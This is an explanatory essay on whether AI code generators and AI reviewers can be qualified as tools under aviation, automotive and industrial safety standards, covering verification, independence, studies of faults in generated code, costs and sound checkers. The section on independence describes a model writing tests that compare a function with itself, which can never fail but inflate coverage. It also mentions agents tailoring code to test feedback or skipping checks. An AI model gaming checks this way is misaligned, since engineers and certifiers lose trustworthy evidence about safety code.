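# Whether AI code generators and AI-assisted verifiers can be qualified as tools for safety-critical software

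## How safety standards decide whether a software tool can be trusted

Tool qualification means showing, with evidence, that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use in a safety-critical project. Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, brakes a car or shuts down a chemical plant. Engineers build and check this software with other software. Compilers translate source code into processor instructions, code generators write source code from diagrams, and test tools and analysers search the result for mistakes. Anyone assessing the safety of the finished product therefore has to assess the tools as well.

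Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and program code, now do many of the same jobs. They write functions, draft tests, review code and sort the warnings that analysers produce. Engineers disagree about what it would take to rely on them. Some would verify everything a model produces and leave the model unqualified. Others would qualify only the checker, a conventional program that accepts or rejects the model's output by fixed rules. A third group would qualify the model itself for a narrow use. All three groups base their arguments on rules that standards committees wrote before language models could program.

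### How a tool can do harm

A compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code is correct, whereas a test tool cannot introduce errors but can miss existing ones. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) bases its account of tool trust on this distinction and shows how much compiled code can differ from its source. Its example is a C function of a few lines that a single test exercises completely. The same test also exercises every machine instruction when the compiler's optimisation is off, but with optimisation turned up, the compiler produces a far longer program with branches the test never enters. According to Bagnara, unit tests that score 100% in the source on MC/DC, a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions, may reach only 50% to 80% in the compiled code.

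Errors in test tools are less visible. In *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe a tool that builds a test program, has it compiled, runs it and compares the results with reference values. The comparison will very likely expose a fault that the compiler introduces into the product's code. But if the compiler corrupts the test program, the comparison may go wrong and miss a fault in the product. Faults can also be missed when a tool overstates how much of the code the tests have covered, because testers then think tests were run when they weren't.

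### The rule on unverified output

No project could practically investigate every text editor and script its engineers use, so standards committees have limited which tools need qualification. The aviation version of their rule is roughly that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity the standard requires and nobody verifies its output.

*Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) traces the rule to DO-178B, the guidance then in force for airborne software. The handbook, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also reproduces three questions from an FAA order. Could the tool add a mistake to the software that goes on board, or overlook one that is already there? Will its output go unverified? Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178B requires? The applicant (the company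 seeking approval) should qualify the tool only if all three answers are yes.

An applicant who qualifies a tool receives certification credit, which DO-178B defines as the authority's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a certification requirement. With this credit, the applicant can count the tool's result as evidence in place of work that people would otherwise do or check. The applicant must show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, but not that it is perfect.

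Companies can therefore choose whether to qualify a tool. Kornecki notes that they used many development tools on certified aircraft projects without qualifying them. DO-178B already required them to verify the result of each transformation, from requirements to design to code, so qualifying a code generator took considerable effort for little benefit. DO-178C, the current guidance, kept the rule that a tool needs qualification if its output is not otherwise verified. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) restates it for organisations that rely on a tool without full manual verification, and Rapita Systems, which makes verification tools, gives its customers the same test.

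A tool can therefore be qualified only for a particular use, since the requirements on the same program change with how engineers use it. Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax. He points out that manually verifying the compiled code reduces or removes the requirements on a compiler, while the requirements on a coding-rule checker increase if engineers cite its results as a reason to skip tests. Vendors may sell a qualification kit, a package of test suites and documents that can cut the user's effort by one to two orders of magnitude, but the final responsibility stays with the user.

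### Aviation: three criteria and five levels

RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the software guidance DO-178C in 2011, together with DO-330, a separate document on qualifying tools. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the guidance sorts software into levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft. Rapita Systems lists the levels as A for a catastrophic effect, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. A developer must satisfy 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E.

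A tool's qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 both cover tools that could only fail to detect an error, but they differ in how much credit the applicant claims. The grades below agree with the correlation table in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the guidance on airborne software from the European regulator, EASA.

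| Tool criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping or reducing other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest grade. Rapita Systems compares the rigour of testing at the strict end of the scale with that for level A software, so a team that wants to trust a code generator for flight controls needs nearly as much evidence about the generator as about the flight controls.

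The distinction between criteria 2 and 3 matters for any tool that reviews code. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant claims credit only for the objective that the code conforms to the standard, but criterion 2 applies if the applicant also uses the result to justify omitting another check. DO-178C is meant to provide several successive verification checks, and the wider claim removes one. At levels A and B, that claim raises the required qualification to TQL-4, for which the tool's developer must document requirements for all the tool's functions and verify that the tool meets them. An applicant who cannot get these records from a vendor can still seek TQL-5 qualification by giving up the wider claim.

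### Cars: impact and detection

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. Engineers first evaluate a tool, then qualify it if the evaluation requires it. Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the two judgements in the evaluation. The first, tool impact, is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The second, tool error detection, rates their confidence that the surrounding process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything lower TD3.

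Together these give the tool confidence level, or TCL. In the mapping that itemis' *Tool Qualification* reproduces, TI1 always leads to TCL1, while TI2 leads to TCL1 with TD1, TCL2 with TD2 and TCL3 with TD3. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. The name misleads many newcomers because the level measures how much confidence the tool's users *need*, so they have the most left to show about a TCL3 tool. The numbering also runs opposite to aviation's, where 1 is the strictest level.

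For TCL2 and TCL3 the standard offers four methods:

- increased confidence from use: a documented record that others have used the tool for the same purpose under comparable conditions;
- evaluation of the tool development process: an assessment of how the supplier built the tool, measured against a suitable standard;
- validation of the software tool: tests showing that the tool's errors either do not occur or will come to light in the intended use;
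- development in accordance with a safety standard: proof that the supplier built the tool itself under rules such as those of ISO 26262.

How strongly each method is recommended depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the function, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, Bagnara's slides show the last two methods as highly recommended and the first two as recommended, so a good reputation among users counts for less at these levels.

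Because the grade depends partly on detection, a company can often redesign its process instead of qualifying its tools. Slotosch and colleagues tried this on an industrial chain of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. The team added checks, many requiring little effort, such as inspecting a log of the options passed to the compiler, and 10 of the 11 dropped to TCL1. Few published figures show the value of output checks this clearly, but these come from a single project and from Validas, a company that sells software for this analysis. The TD grades also rest on expert judgement rather than measured detection rates. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* reports that most tools have impact TI2, so the TCL of most tools depends on their detection grade.

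### Industry in general: three classes

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Part 3 covers software, and its 2010 edition sorts off-line support tools into three classes. *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024) gives examples of each. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser or a program that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as an optimising compiler, generates output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. The user of a T3 tool must have evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation.

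A tool's class depends on what the tool produces, and checking that output does not change the class. Slotosch and colleagues complain that a T3 tool can therefore never avoid qualification. However, an assessment template from The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, lists checks on a tool's output among the possible mitigations. It also has assessors ask how much the project relies on each T2 and T3 tool and how the tool could fail. EL-Sayed criticizes the 2010 edition because it does not scale the demands on T2 and T3 tools to the system's integrity level and does not require a risk assessment for tools.

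A revision that addresses both complaints is close to publication. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and an annex contains new requirements for support tools. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. According to EL-Sayed's 2024 account of the draft, the user assesses the impact of the tool's errors, the seriousness of the safety function on a four-level scale, and the means of detecting errors. Together these determine which of four grades of confidence the tool requires. For a tool that generates code for the most serious functions, the grade is 1 if checks on the tool's direct output catch its errors, 3 if later checks catch them, and 4 if there are no such checks. The general standard is thus moving towards the automotive approach.

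### One function under three schemes

Suppose a tool writes a function from a written requirement. The function might convert a pilot's stick movement into an elevator command in an aircraft (level A), convert pedal pressure into braking force in a car (ASIL D), or apply the emergency brake in a factory hoist. Engineers on one project might review and test all the tool's code as thoroughly as if a person had written it, while engineers on another might put the function into the product relying only on the tool.

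| Scheme | Engineers verify all the output | Engineers trust the output |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | No qualification | Criterion 1 at level A: TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1: TCL1, no qualification | TI2 and TD3: TCL3, qualification with the highest rigour |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | T3, with the checks as a mitigation | T3, with no checks to fall back on |
| IEC 61508-3 (draft third edition) | Grade 1 of 4 | Grade 4 of 4 |

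Under both the aviation and automotive schemes, a developer who checks all of a tool's output can avoid having to qualify the tool. An aviation applicant does so by answering "no" to the question about unverified output, so the tool is never assigned a qualification level. A car maker still has to grade the tool, but the resulting grade requires no qualification. To justify that grade, the car maker must show with high confidence that its reviews and tests would catch the tool's errors, which is harder when those errors are unfamiliar. The factory scheme requires evidence about the tool itself even when its output is checked, although good checks may reduce the amount needed.

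The classifications change when a person writes the elevator function and the tool reviews it. The tool can then at worst miss a defect, so an aviation applicant needs only TQL-5 to count the review towards its objective, or TQL-4 if the review also replaces some testing. Under ISO 26262 the reviewer stays at TI2, because failing to detect an error counts as impact, as introducing one does. It is rated TCL3, the same as the generator, unless a later step would catch the errors it missed. Under IEC 61508 it is classed as T2. A company working in all three industries could therefore face a light qualification in one and the heaviest in another for the same review tool.

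### What qualification assumes of a tool

Every scheme assumes that somebody can write down what the tool should do. Under DO-330, the user does this in the tool operational requirements. Kornecki's handbook lists what these requirements contain under the older guidance: the tool's functions, environment, installation and expected responses, including those under abnormal conditions. Pothon explains that the requirements only need to cover the functions the project will use. At the stricter levels, the developer must also supply requirements for everything the tool can do, so that nobody overlooks a function that could interfere.

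The tool must also have an identified version. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 allows a qualification to be reused without further work only if the level, records, operating environment, operational requirements and tool version all stay identical. If the tool changes, the user analyses the impact and renews the affected parts of the qualification. EL-Sayed says the IEC rule requires each new version to be qualified. The version also includes the tool's settings. Bagnara counts 112 points on which the C99 language standard leaves behaviour to the compiler, and warns that changing a single compiler option can leave an analyser examining, in effect, the wrong program.

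Trust in a tool also depends on how its faults are handled. The 61508 Association's template mentions listing known bugs with ways to avoid them, and optionally restricting which functions engineers may use. For example, a project can use a compiler that mishandles one language feature as long as everyone knows which feature it is and a coding rule forbids it. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors by mathematical methods, says DO-330 would require, among other things, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies in that program.

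Finally, it must be possible to test whether the tool behaves correctly. A published language standard defines how a compiler should behave, so testers know the correct result for each case. Bagnara says a proper validation suite needs thousands of tests for a coding-rule checker and tens of thousands for a compiler. The tests must run in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration the project uses. Engineers often add that the tool must be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input in the same environment.

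These conditions are hard to meet even for conventional tools. Kornecki observed in 2007 that commercial code generators embed their translating component in a larger product and that vendors seldom disclose how it works. According to the handbook, attempts at qualification were "most likely doomed" without that disclosure or a tool built in-house. DO-330 has since made provision for purchased tools, and Pothon describes a section that lets the applicant fill gaps in the vendor's records.

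### A language model as a tool

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. The model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across enormous collections of text and source code. Its developers then train it further on worked examples and on tasks where they can score its attempts. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how well such models follow the MISRA coding rules for critical C++ software, describes how a developer states an intent in plain language, in a text called the prompt, and receives source code in return. To produce each token of that code, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one, usually with some randomness.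 The model then repeats the computation with that token added to the text. Many products wrap this process in an agent, a program that lets the model read a project's files, run the compiler and the tests, and revise its code using the error messages, often through many rounds before a person looks at the result.

Each of these assumptions is harder to satisfy for an AI model, though not equally so. A user can still write operational requirements for a narrow task, but nobody can specify a general model's correct output for every input, as the C standard does for a compiler. The version includes the model's parameter values, the sampling settings, the serving software and, for an agent, the prompt template and every tool it may call. A vendor may change several of these without the user's involvement. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) identifies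 the cost of requalifying each new version as a particular difficulty for models because they improve so fast. *ESBMC* reports the same difficulty for an ordinary research tool with frequent releases, so the pace of change is only partly an AI problem. Known faults are harder to list for a model than for a compiler, because a compiler bug is tied to a language feature that a team can ban, whereas a model may handle a request correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Testing the model is also of limited use, since success on a thousand prompts is weak evidence about the next one, and repeating a prompt may produce different code. However, the generated code is ordinary source text, which engineers can review, compile and test as they would a colleague's.

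## The view that all AI output must be independently verified

Engineers who want all AI output verified would treat a language model the way certification treats a programmer, as an untrusted author whose work is not accepted until someone else has checked it. DO-178C has no procedure for qualifying programmers. They may solve the same problem differently on different days or leave halfway through a project, and they cannot say in advance what they will write for every requirement, so certification examines the code they produce.

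Under this approach, most of the properties that make a model hard to qualify no longer matter. The team puts the generated file under version control and verifies that file, so the model doesn't have to be able to reproduce it. If the vendor replaces the model, the verified code stays the same, and the team checks the new model's output in the same way. No one has to specify the correct output for every possible prompt, because each function already has a requirement that defines what it must do. Teams can also adopt this approach today under the existing standards.

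### Why verified output needs no qualified generator

DO-178C's objectives apply to the code, whoever wrote it. Source code must comply with its requirements and with the software architecture, follow the coding standard, trace back to a requirement, and be verifiable, accurate and consistent. A team that gets a function from a language model must meet all of these objectives for it.

A model that writes code automates part of the coding process, but under the rule on unverified output it does not need to be qualified as long as the team carries out the full verification.

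The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, reaches the same conclusion in *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper with no official standing. According to the paper, a tool that could introduce an error needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its output independently of the tool. A typical aerospace project leaves its compiler unqualified because testing the application verifies the compiler's output. But if nobody reviews level A source code against the diagrams it was generated from, the generator must meet the 76 objectives of TQL-1, compared with 14 at TQL-5.

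AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* explains that the applicant must verify a tool's output through the process in section 6 of DO-178C. Reading an AI's suggestion and finding it plausible does not meet that requirement. According to Pothon's account of conventional code generators, a qualified generator can earn credit for six source-code objectives, with exceptions such as worst-case execution time, because its developer has already verified the rules by which it translates a model into code. A team with an unqualified generator gets none of that credit and must verify the code directly.

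ISO 26262 requires the team to write the argument down. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* explains that the clause on tools applies when required tasks rely on the tool working correctly. A model that writes braking code could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. The team then lists the ways the code could be wrong and the review, analysis or test that would catch each one. If these measures justify the detection grade TD1, the model is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* says that TD1 means in practice that users should not rely on the tool's correctness and must verify everything it produces.

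Conventional generators are already accepted on this basis. The chip maker NXP rates EB tresos Studio, a program that generates configuration code for drivers, as TI2 and TD1 because engineers test and review its output. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, expect the same rating for a tool at NVIDIA that uses language models to review software requirements. They divided its operation into eight phases and analyzed how an error in each could reach the user. The tool cannot edit a requirement, and nobody may cite it as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

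High detection is not automatic, however. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* generally puts the company's own testing tool, Reactis, at TCL3 because most of its uses involve at least one error graded TD3 for detection. The consultancy LHP therefore advises teams to do the evaluation explicitly before assuming that a generative AI workflow qualifies for TCL1.

Listing the possible errors is the hard part when the tool is a language model. A configuration generator has a limited range of outputs, and its users know roughly what can go wrong. Researchers have begun to compile lists of errors for language models. Nouri's *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* compares six models, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, on four safety-related driving tasks and catalogues their most frequent faults to help human reviewers. Such a catalogue supports part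 of a TD1 argument, but for rare faults the team has to rely on general checks that don't depend on knowing the error beforehand.

### What full verification involves

Suppose a model has written the function that turns a pilot's stick movement into an elevator command. A reviewer compares the code with its requirement, and a static analyser checks it against the coding standard. Testers derive test cases from the requirement, including some with abnormal inputs such as an out-of-range sensor value. They run the tests and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests executed. Finally, the team records which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests check it.

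Coverage is especially useful for generated code because it can expose behaviour that nobody asked for. If the model adds a default value or a special case, tests based on the requirement may never reach it. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the team must deal with such code because running untested code by accident is a significant risk. At level A, the team must also verify any compiled code that does not correspond directly to source statements.

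*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes this kind of work on a drone whose software included automatically generated code. The developers aimed for level B. They ran static analysis, measured coverage and used bounded model checking to check safety properties and look for memory leaks. Bounded model checking searches a program's possible executions, up to a set length, for violations of stated properties.

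Much of this checking depends on other tools, which are also subject to the qualification rule. *ESBMC* says that a team using its bounded model checker must either qualify it or have its results checked independently. A project with an unqualified AI generator may therefore still contain several qualified tools, all of them conventional.

The team also needs to know which items a machine wrote. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, argues that a project using an unqualified model must be able to trace every AI-generated item and tell whether anyone has reviewed it. Otherwise a draft requirement or test can be mistaken for a reviewed one. Seres, whose company develops AI software for this kind of work, thinks qualifying the model under DO-330 instead is not feasible at present. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, recommend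 logging the prompt, the context supplied with it, the model's identifier and the analyser's reports. They work at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO's engineers.

### Who must be independent of whom

DO-178C requires independence for many objectives at levels A and B. V-Model Extension's documentation page *DO-178C* describes this as verification by someone, or something, other than the developer. With generated code, it is less clear who the developer is. The engineer who wrote the prompt and accepted the answer has already chosen one reading of the requirement and is likely to read the code the same way, so a second engineer should do the independent review.

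A second run of the same model is a poor substitute for that engineer. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can both miss the same defect. They also reason that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check", so they let developers start the checks themselves.

Tool engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Slotosch and colleagues recommend a second, independently developed tool as a general safeguard, but they point out that different compilers for embedded systems may contain the same commercial parser and so share its faults. Pothon lists separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches as ways to keep one error from affecting both a tool and its checker. Two language models from different companies may meet the first two conditions and still share mistakes, because their training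 data overlap.

A model's own tests don't count as independent evidence either. Seres gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calls the function with a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an expected value obtained by calling the same function. The test can never fail, yet it raises the coverage figure because it runs the code. Less obviously, a model can misread a requirement, write the wrong code and then write a test that expects the wrong answer. DO-178C has an objective that test procedures be correct, so somebody must compare each generated test with the requirement before its result can count as evidence.

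### Faults in machine-written safety code

Published studies have found many faults in generated code, although most tested models that are now old. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, from 2025, gave the free versions of five chatbots a single prompt asking for a C++ program that implemented popular checksum algorithms and was "100% compliant" with the MISRA rules. The chatbots were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3), Gemini (Gemini 2.0 Flash), Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. The three named models date from 2024 or early 2025. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a static analyser found 13 violations in DeepSeek's (the only one that failed to build), 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's.

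The counts make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, and only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum algorithms. ChatGPT corrected it on request. One answer per chatbot is too little to rank them, but telling them in the prompt to follow the rules was not enough to make any of the five comply.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, also tested how the code behaved. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, write C++ code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Whenever a check failed, the model tried again. Across three runs, it needed an average of 16.3 iterations to pass every check, including 4.3 for static analysis that included MISRA rules and 8 for unit tests. Kirchner and Knoll argue for withholding the details of failed tests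 so that the model cannot tailor its code to them. In simulation, all three finished versions followed the lead car at about 10 metres and kept their braking within the limit of 5 m/s². The experiment was small, covering one function with few requirements, but about half of the iterations were needed to correct the behaviour of code that already compiled.

*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) has the largest sample, with 5,000 C programming tasks chosen to expose weaknesses relevant to embedded systems. Without help, the models failed to produce code that compiled in up to 46% of cases, and their security defect rates reached 49%. Feedback from a compiler and two analysis tools, plus examples of earlier repairs, reduced CodeLlama 7B's security defect rate from 49% to 19%. CodeLlama 7B dates from 2023 and is very small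 by current standards, so these rates are a poor guide to today's models. The improvement is more informative because it shows how many faults automatic checks can remove before a person looks at the code.

Zinovyeva and colleagues compared AI-generated code with code written by AUMOVIO's engineers. They used 822 functions from production software, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and gave each model the documentation, requirements and interfaces it needed to write each function from scratch. The models were three versions of Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro, released between late 2024 and mid-2025. Automatic checkers counted how often each function broke coding or architecture rules modelled on automotive standards.

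| Average violations per function | Generated code, best to worst model | Engineers' code |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding rules | 1.22 to 1.80 | 2.45 |
| C, architecture rules | 0.54 to 1.84 | 2.20 |
| C++, coding rules | 1.25 to 2.88 | 0.84 |
| C++, architecture rules | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that the models wrote better C than the engineers, although their results seem to support it for every model. Their checkers only match patterns in the text. They reward the models for putting a guard in front of nearly every pointer, while an engineer often leaves the guard out because the calling function has already made the check. The extra branches take up memory and complicate timing analysis, and at the stricter levels testers have to cover or justify them. The study did not compile the code or run tests on it, so the figures are not fault rates. In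 a two-week pilot with nine developers, only one said the assistant's output always conformed to the rules, while five chose "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never".

The newest model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) tested it alongside GPT-4o on two modules of Scania truck software. The researchers compiled each result, tried to prove mathematically that it met its functional specification, and checked it against MISRA rules and rules on how the module may interact with others. On the simpler module, Sonnet 4.6 passed every check in both reported runs. The human-written version had six MISRA violations, probably because Scania allows some departures from the standard rules. On the harder module, the human-written version passed the functional proof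 within the ten-minute limit, but none of the three generated versions did.

A proof can run out of time even when the code is correct. The prover needs annotations on loops and helper functions, which the model was expected to supply, and these may have been at fault. The researchers also struggled to write the formal specification for this module because the natural-language requirements were poor and relied on unwritten company conventions. The results are preliminary, since only six runs were reported and stronger models have appeared since. The results suggest that newer models can write a small module that compiles and follows the coding rules, and that checking the code against its requirements is the harder part of verification.

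These fault rates do not determine whether a team may use an unqualified generator. The team would have to verify the code even if the model never made a mistake, and it may use a poor model as long as it catches the errors. The rates do affect the cost, and they affect the risk to the extent that reviewers and tests miss faults.

### The ELISA working position

Engineers who want to use Linux in safety-critical systems have adopted much the same approach for now. Enabling Linux in Safety Applications (ELISA), an open-source project that lays the groundwork for such uses, held a workshop in London with Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, from 9 to 11 June 2026. According to the project's recap, the working assumption is to use AI, keep a human in the loop, and claim no credit for AI output until the qualification standards catch up.

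Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes operating systems for critical equipment, gave the reasoning for this view in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026). Charrier argued that a model's results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a qualification process designed for predictable behaviour. He also questioned whether anyone could estimate how many defects a model would miss or explain how it reached a decision. These are reasons to deny a model credit but not to avoid using it, and Charrier recommended models for jobs such as drafting requirements for existing code and generating tests from plain-language descriptions.

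Claiming no credit means that engineers still review a file in full even if a model has reviewed it and found nothing wrong. Saracino and Di Miscio, who presented the NVIDIA work at the same workshop, are slightly less strict. They would let the AI reviewer's findings serve as supporting evidence, but the formal claim would still be that people validated the requirements with the tool's assistance. They would also introduce AI reviewers well before AI generators, because a reviewer that cannot edit anything has no way to introduce errors into the product.

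Practitioners treat this view as a working assumption, but it does not bind regulators. Workshop participants noted that standards committees were still deciding how AI-assisted tools fit into existing frameworks, and that the automotive, aviation and medical sectors were moving at different speeds. In one example of the need for human checks, a presenter told the audience to disregard a cost comparison in the slides because an AI search tool had made up the figure.

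### How much time an unqualified generator can save

Verifying all AI output is expensive. Validas, whose business is tool qualification, points out that a TCL1 tool can cost more than a qualified one when finding its errors depends on manual code review. The more general objection is that a generator speeds up coding, which may be only a small part of a safety-critical project.

A hypothetical project takes 10,000 hours, with 1,000 spent on coding, 5,000 on verification and 4,000 on everything else, such as requirements, design and dealings with the authority. Of the verification hours, 3,000 go into preparation, such as drafting test cases and recording links to requirements. These figures are invented.

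| Assumption | Coding | Verification | Other work | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | – |
| AI halves coding time | 500 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| AI halves coding time, but verification takes 10% longer | 500 | 5,500 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
| AI halves coding time and cuts verification preparation by a third | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 15% |

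Even a generator that made coding instantaneous would save only a tenth of the project's hours. More generally, suppose coding takes a share *c* of the effort and verification a share *v*. If the model saves a fraction *s* of the coding time but increases verification time by a fraction *g*, the project saves *cs* − *vg* of its total effort. In this project, with coding time halved, the benefit disappears once verification takes 10% longer. That could easily happen if the code contains unnecessary branches, or if reviewers have no author to ask why a line is there. Automatic repair before the review reduces verification time by removing many of the simpler faults, and it takes little of the engineers' time.

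Supporters of full verification reply that AI can also help with the verification work. In the last row of the table, AI cuts preparation time by a third, after allowing for the time engineers spend checking its drafts, and the total saving is three times that from faster coding alone. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) goes much further, proposing an automotive toolchain in which AI tools design the architecture, write code and tests, and carry out reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage validate the results, so few human interventions remain. The toolchain is still a proposal, however, and reducing human involvement makes it more dependent on those conventional checks.

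Some of the benefit may be better checking rather than saved time. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that thousands of project documents and other items form tens of millions of pairs to compare for consistency, which would take people tens of thousands of working days. An AI reviewer can look for contradictions that a team would never have time to find. Developers in the AUMOVIO pilot also ran the assistant's checking function on code they had written themselves, and named it as their most-used function slightly more often than generating or editing code.

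In the example project, 2,000 hours of verification remain even if AI does all the coding and preparation without taking any of the engineers' time. Engineers spend those hours reviewing the material, running the tests and judging the results. To reduce them, the team would have to accept a tool's output in place of an engineer's judgment, which requires a qualified tool.

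## The view that only the checker needs to be qualified

A conventional program can replace some of that judgement. If a prover shows that a function meets its requirement for every permitted input, engineers don't have to establish this by reading the code. Like advocates of full verification, supporters of this view would leave the language model unqualified, but they would qualify the checker and claim certification credit for its results.

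### Finding an answer and checking one

Every compiler must assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. A valid assignment is much easier to check than to find. The problem amounts to colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. With 1,000 variables and 16 registers there are about 10^1204 possible assignments, and every known method of finding a valid one can take impractically long on some graphs. A checker only has to go through the connections once and compare the colours at each end. This takes perhaps a dozen lines of code, and the result doesn't depend on whether the assignment came from an algorithm, a guess or a language model.

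Mathematical proofs are similar. An expert may need months to find a proof that a program meets its specification, but in a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

The general guarantee concerns a checker that receives a specification *S*, a program *P* and a certificate *c*. The certificate is any extra material that makes checking easy, such as a proof. The checker is sound if the following holds:

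> For every *S*, *P* and *c*: if Check(*S*, *P*, *c*) accepts, then *P* satisfies *S*.

This statement does not mention the generator, so it requires no assumptions about the generator's training, its version, or whether it gives the same answer twice. The assumptions behind tool qualification apply instead to the checker, which has a fixed version and documented rules.

Ordinary tests give a weaker guarantee than a sound checker, and the difference grows when a model can keep trying. Suppose each attempt produces a correct program with probability *p* and a wrong program that still passes with probability *q*. If the team keeps the first program that passes, and correct programs always pass, that program is wrong with probability *q*/(*p* + *q*). With *q* at 1%, this is about 2% for a generator that is right half the time, but about 17% for one that is right only 5% of the time. The quality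 of the generator therefore affects how much the team can trust code that passes its tests. With a sound checker, *q* is zero, so a poor generator uses more computing time but does not make the accepted program less trustworthy.

A sound checker can still reject correct programs. That may have happened with the harder Scania module, whose proofs ran out of time. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

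### From proof-carrying code to CompCert

Computer scientists developed this approach long before language models, to use code or tools they had no reason to trust. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in the mid-1990s for cases such as an operating system that runs a stranger's program inside its kernel. The system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only certain areas of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program it receives, the system derives a logical formula that must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the proof still shows that the altered program is safe. The system needs only a formula generator and a proof checker, because the supplier does the harder task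 of finding the proof.

*Keel* (2026) applies the idea to BPF programs, which users load into the Linux kernel. Its proof checker is formally verified, and it did not crash, hang or leak memory when tested on about 64 million deliberately damaged certificates. The same tests exposed five bugs in an earlier, unverified checker.

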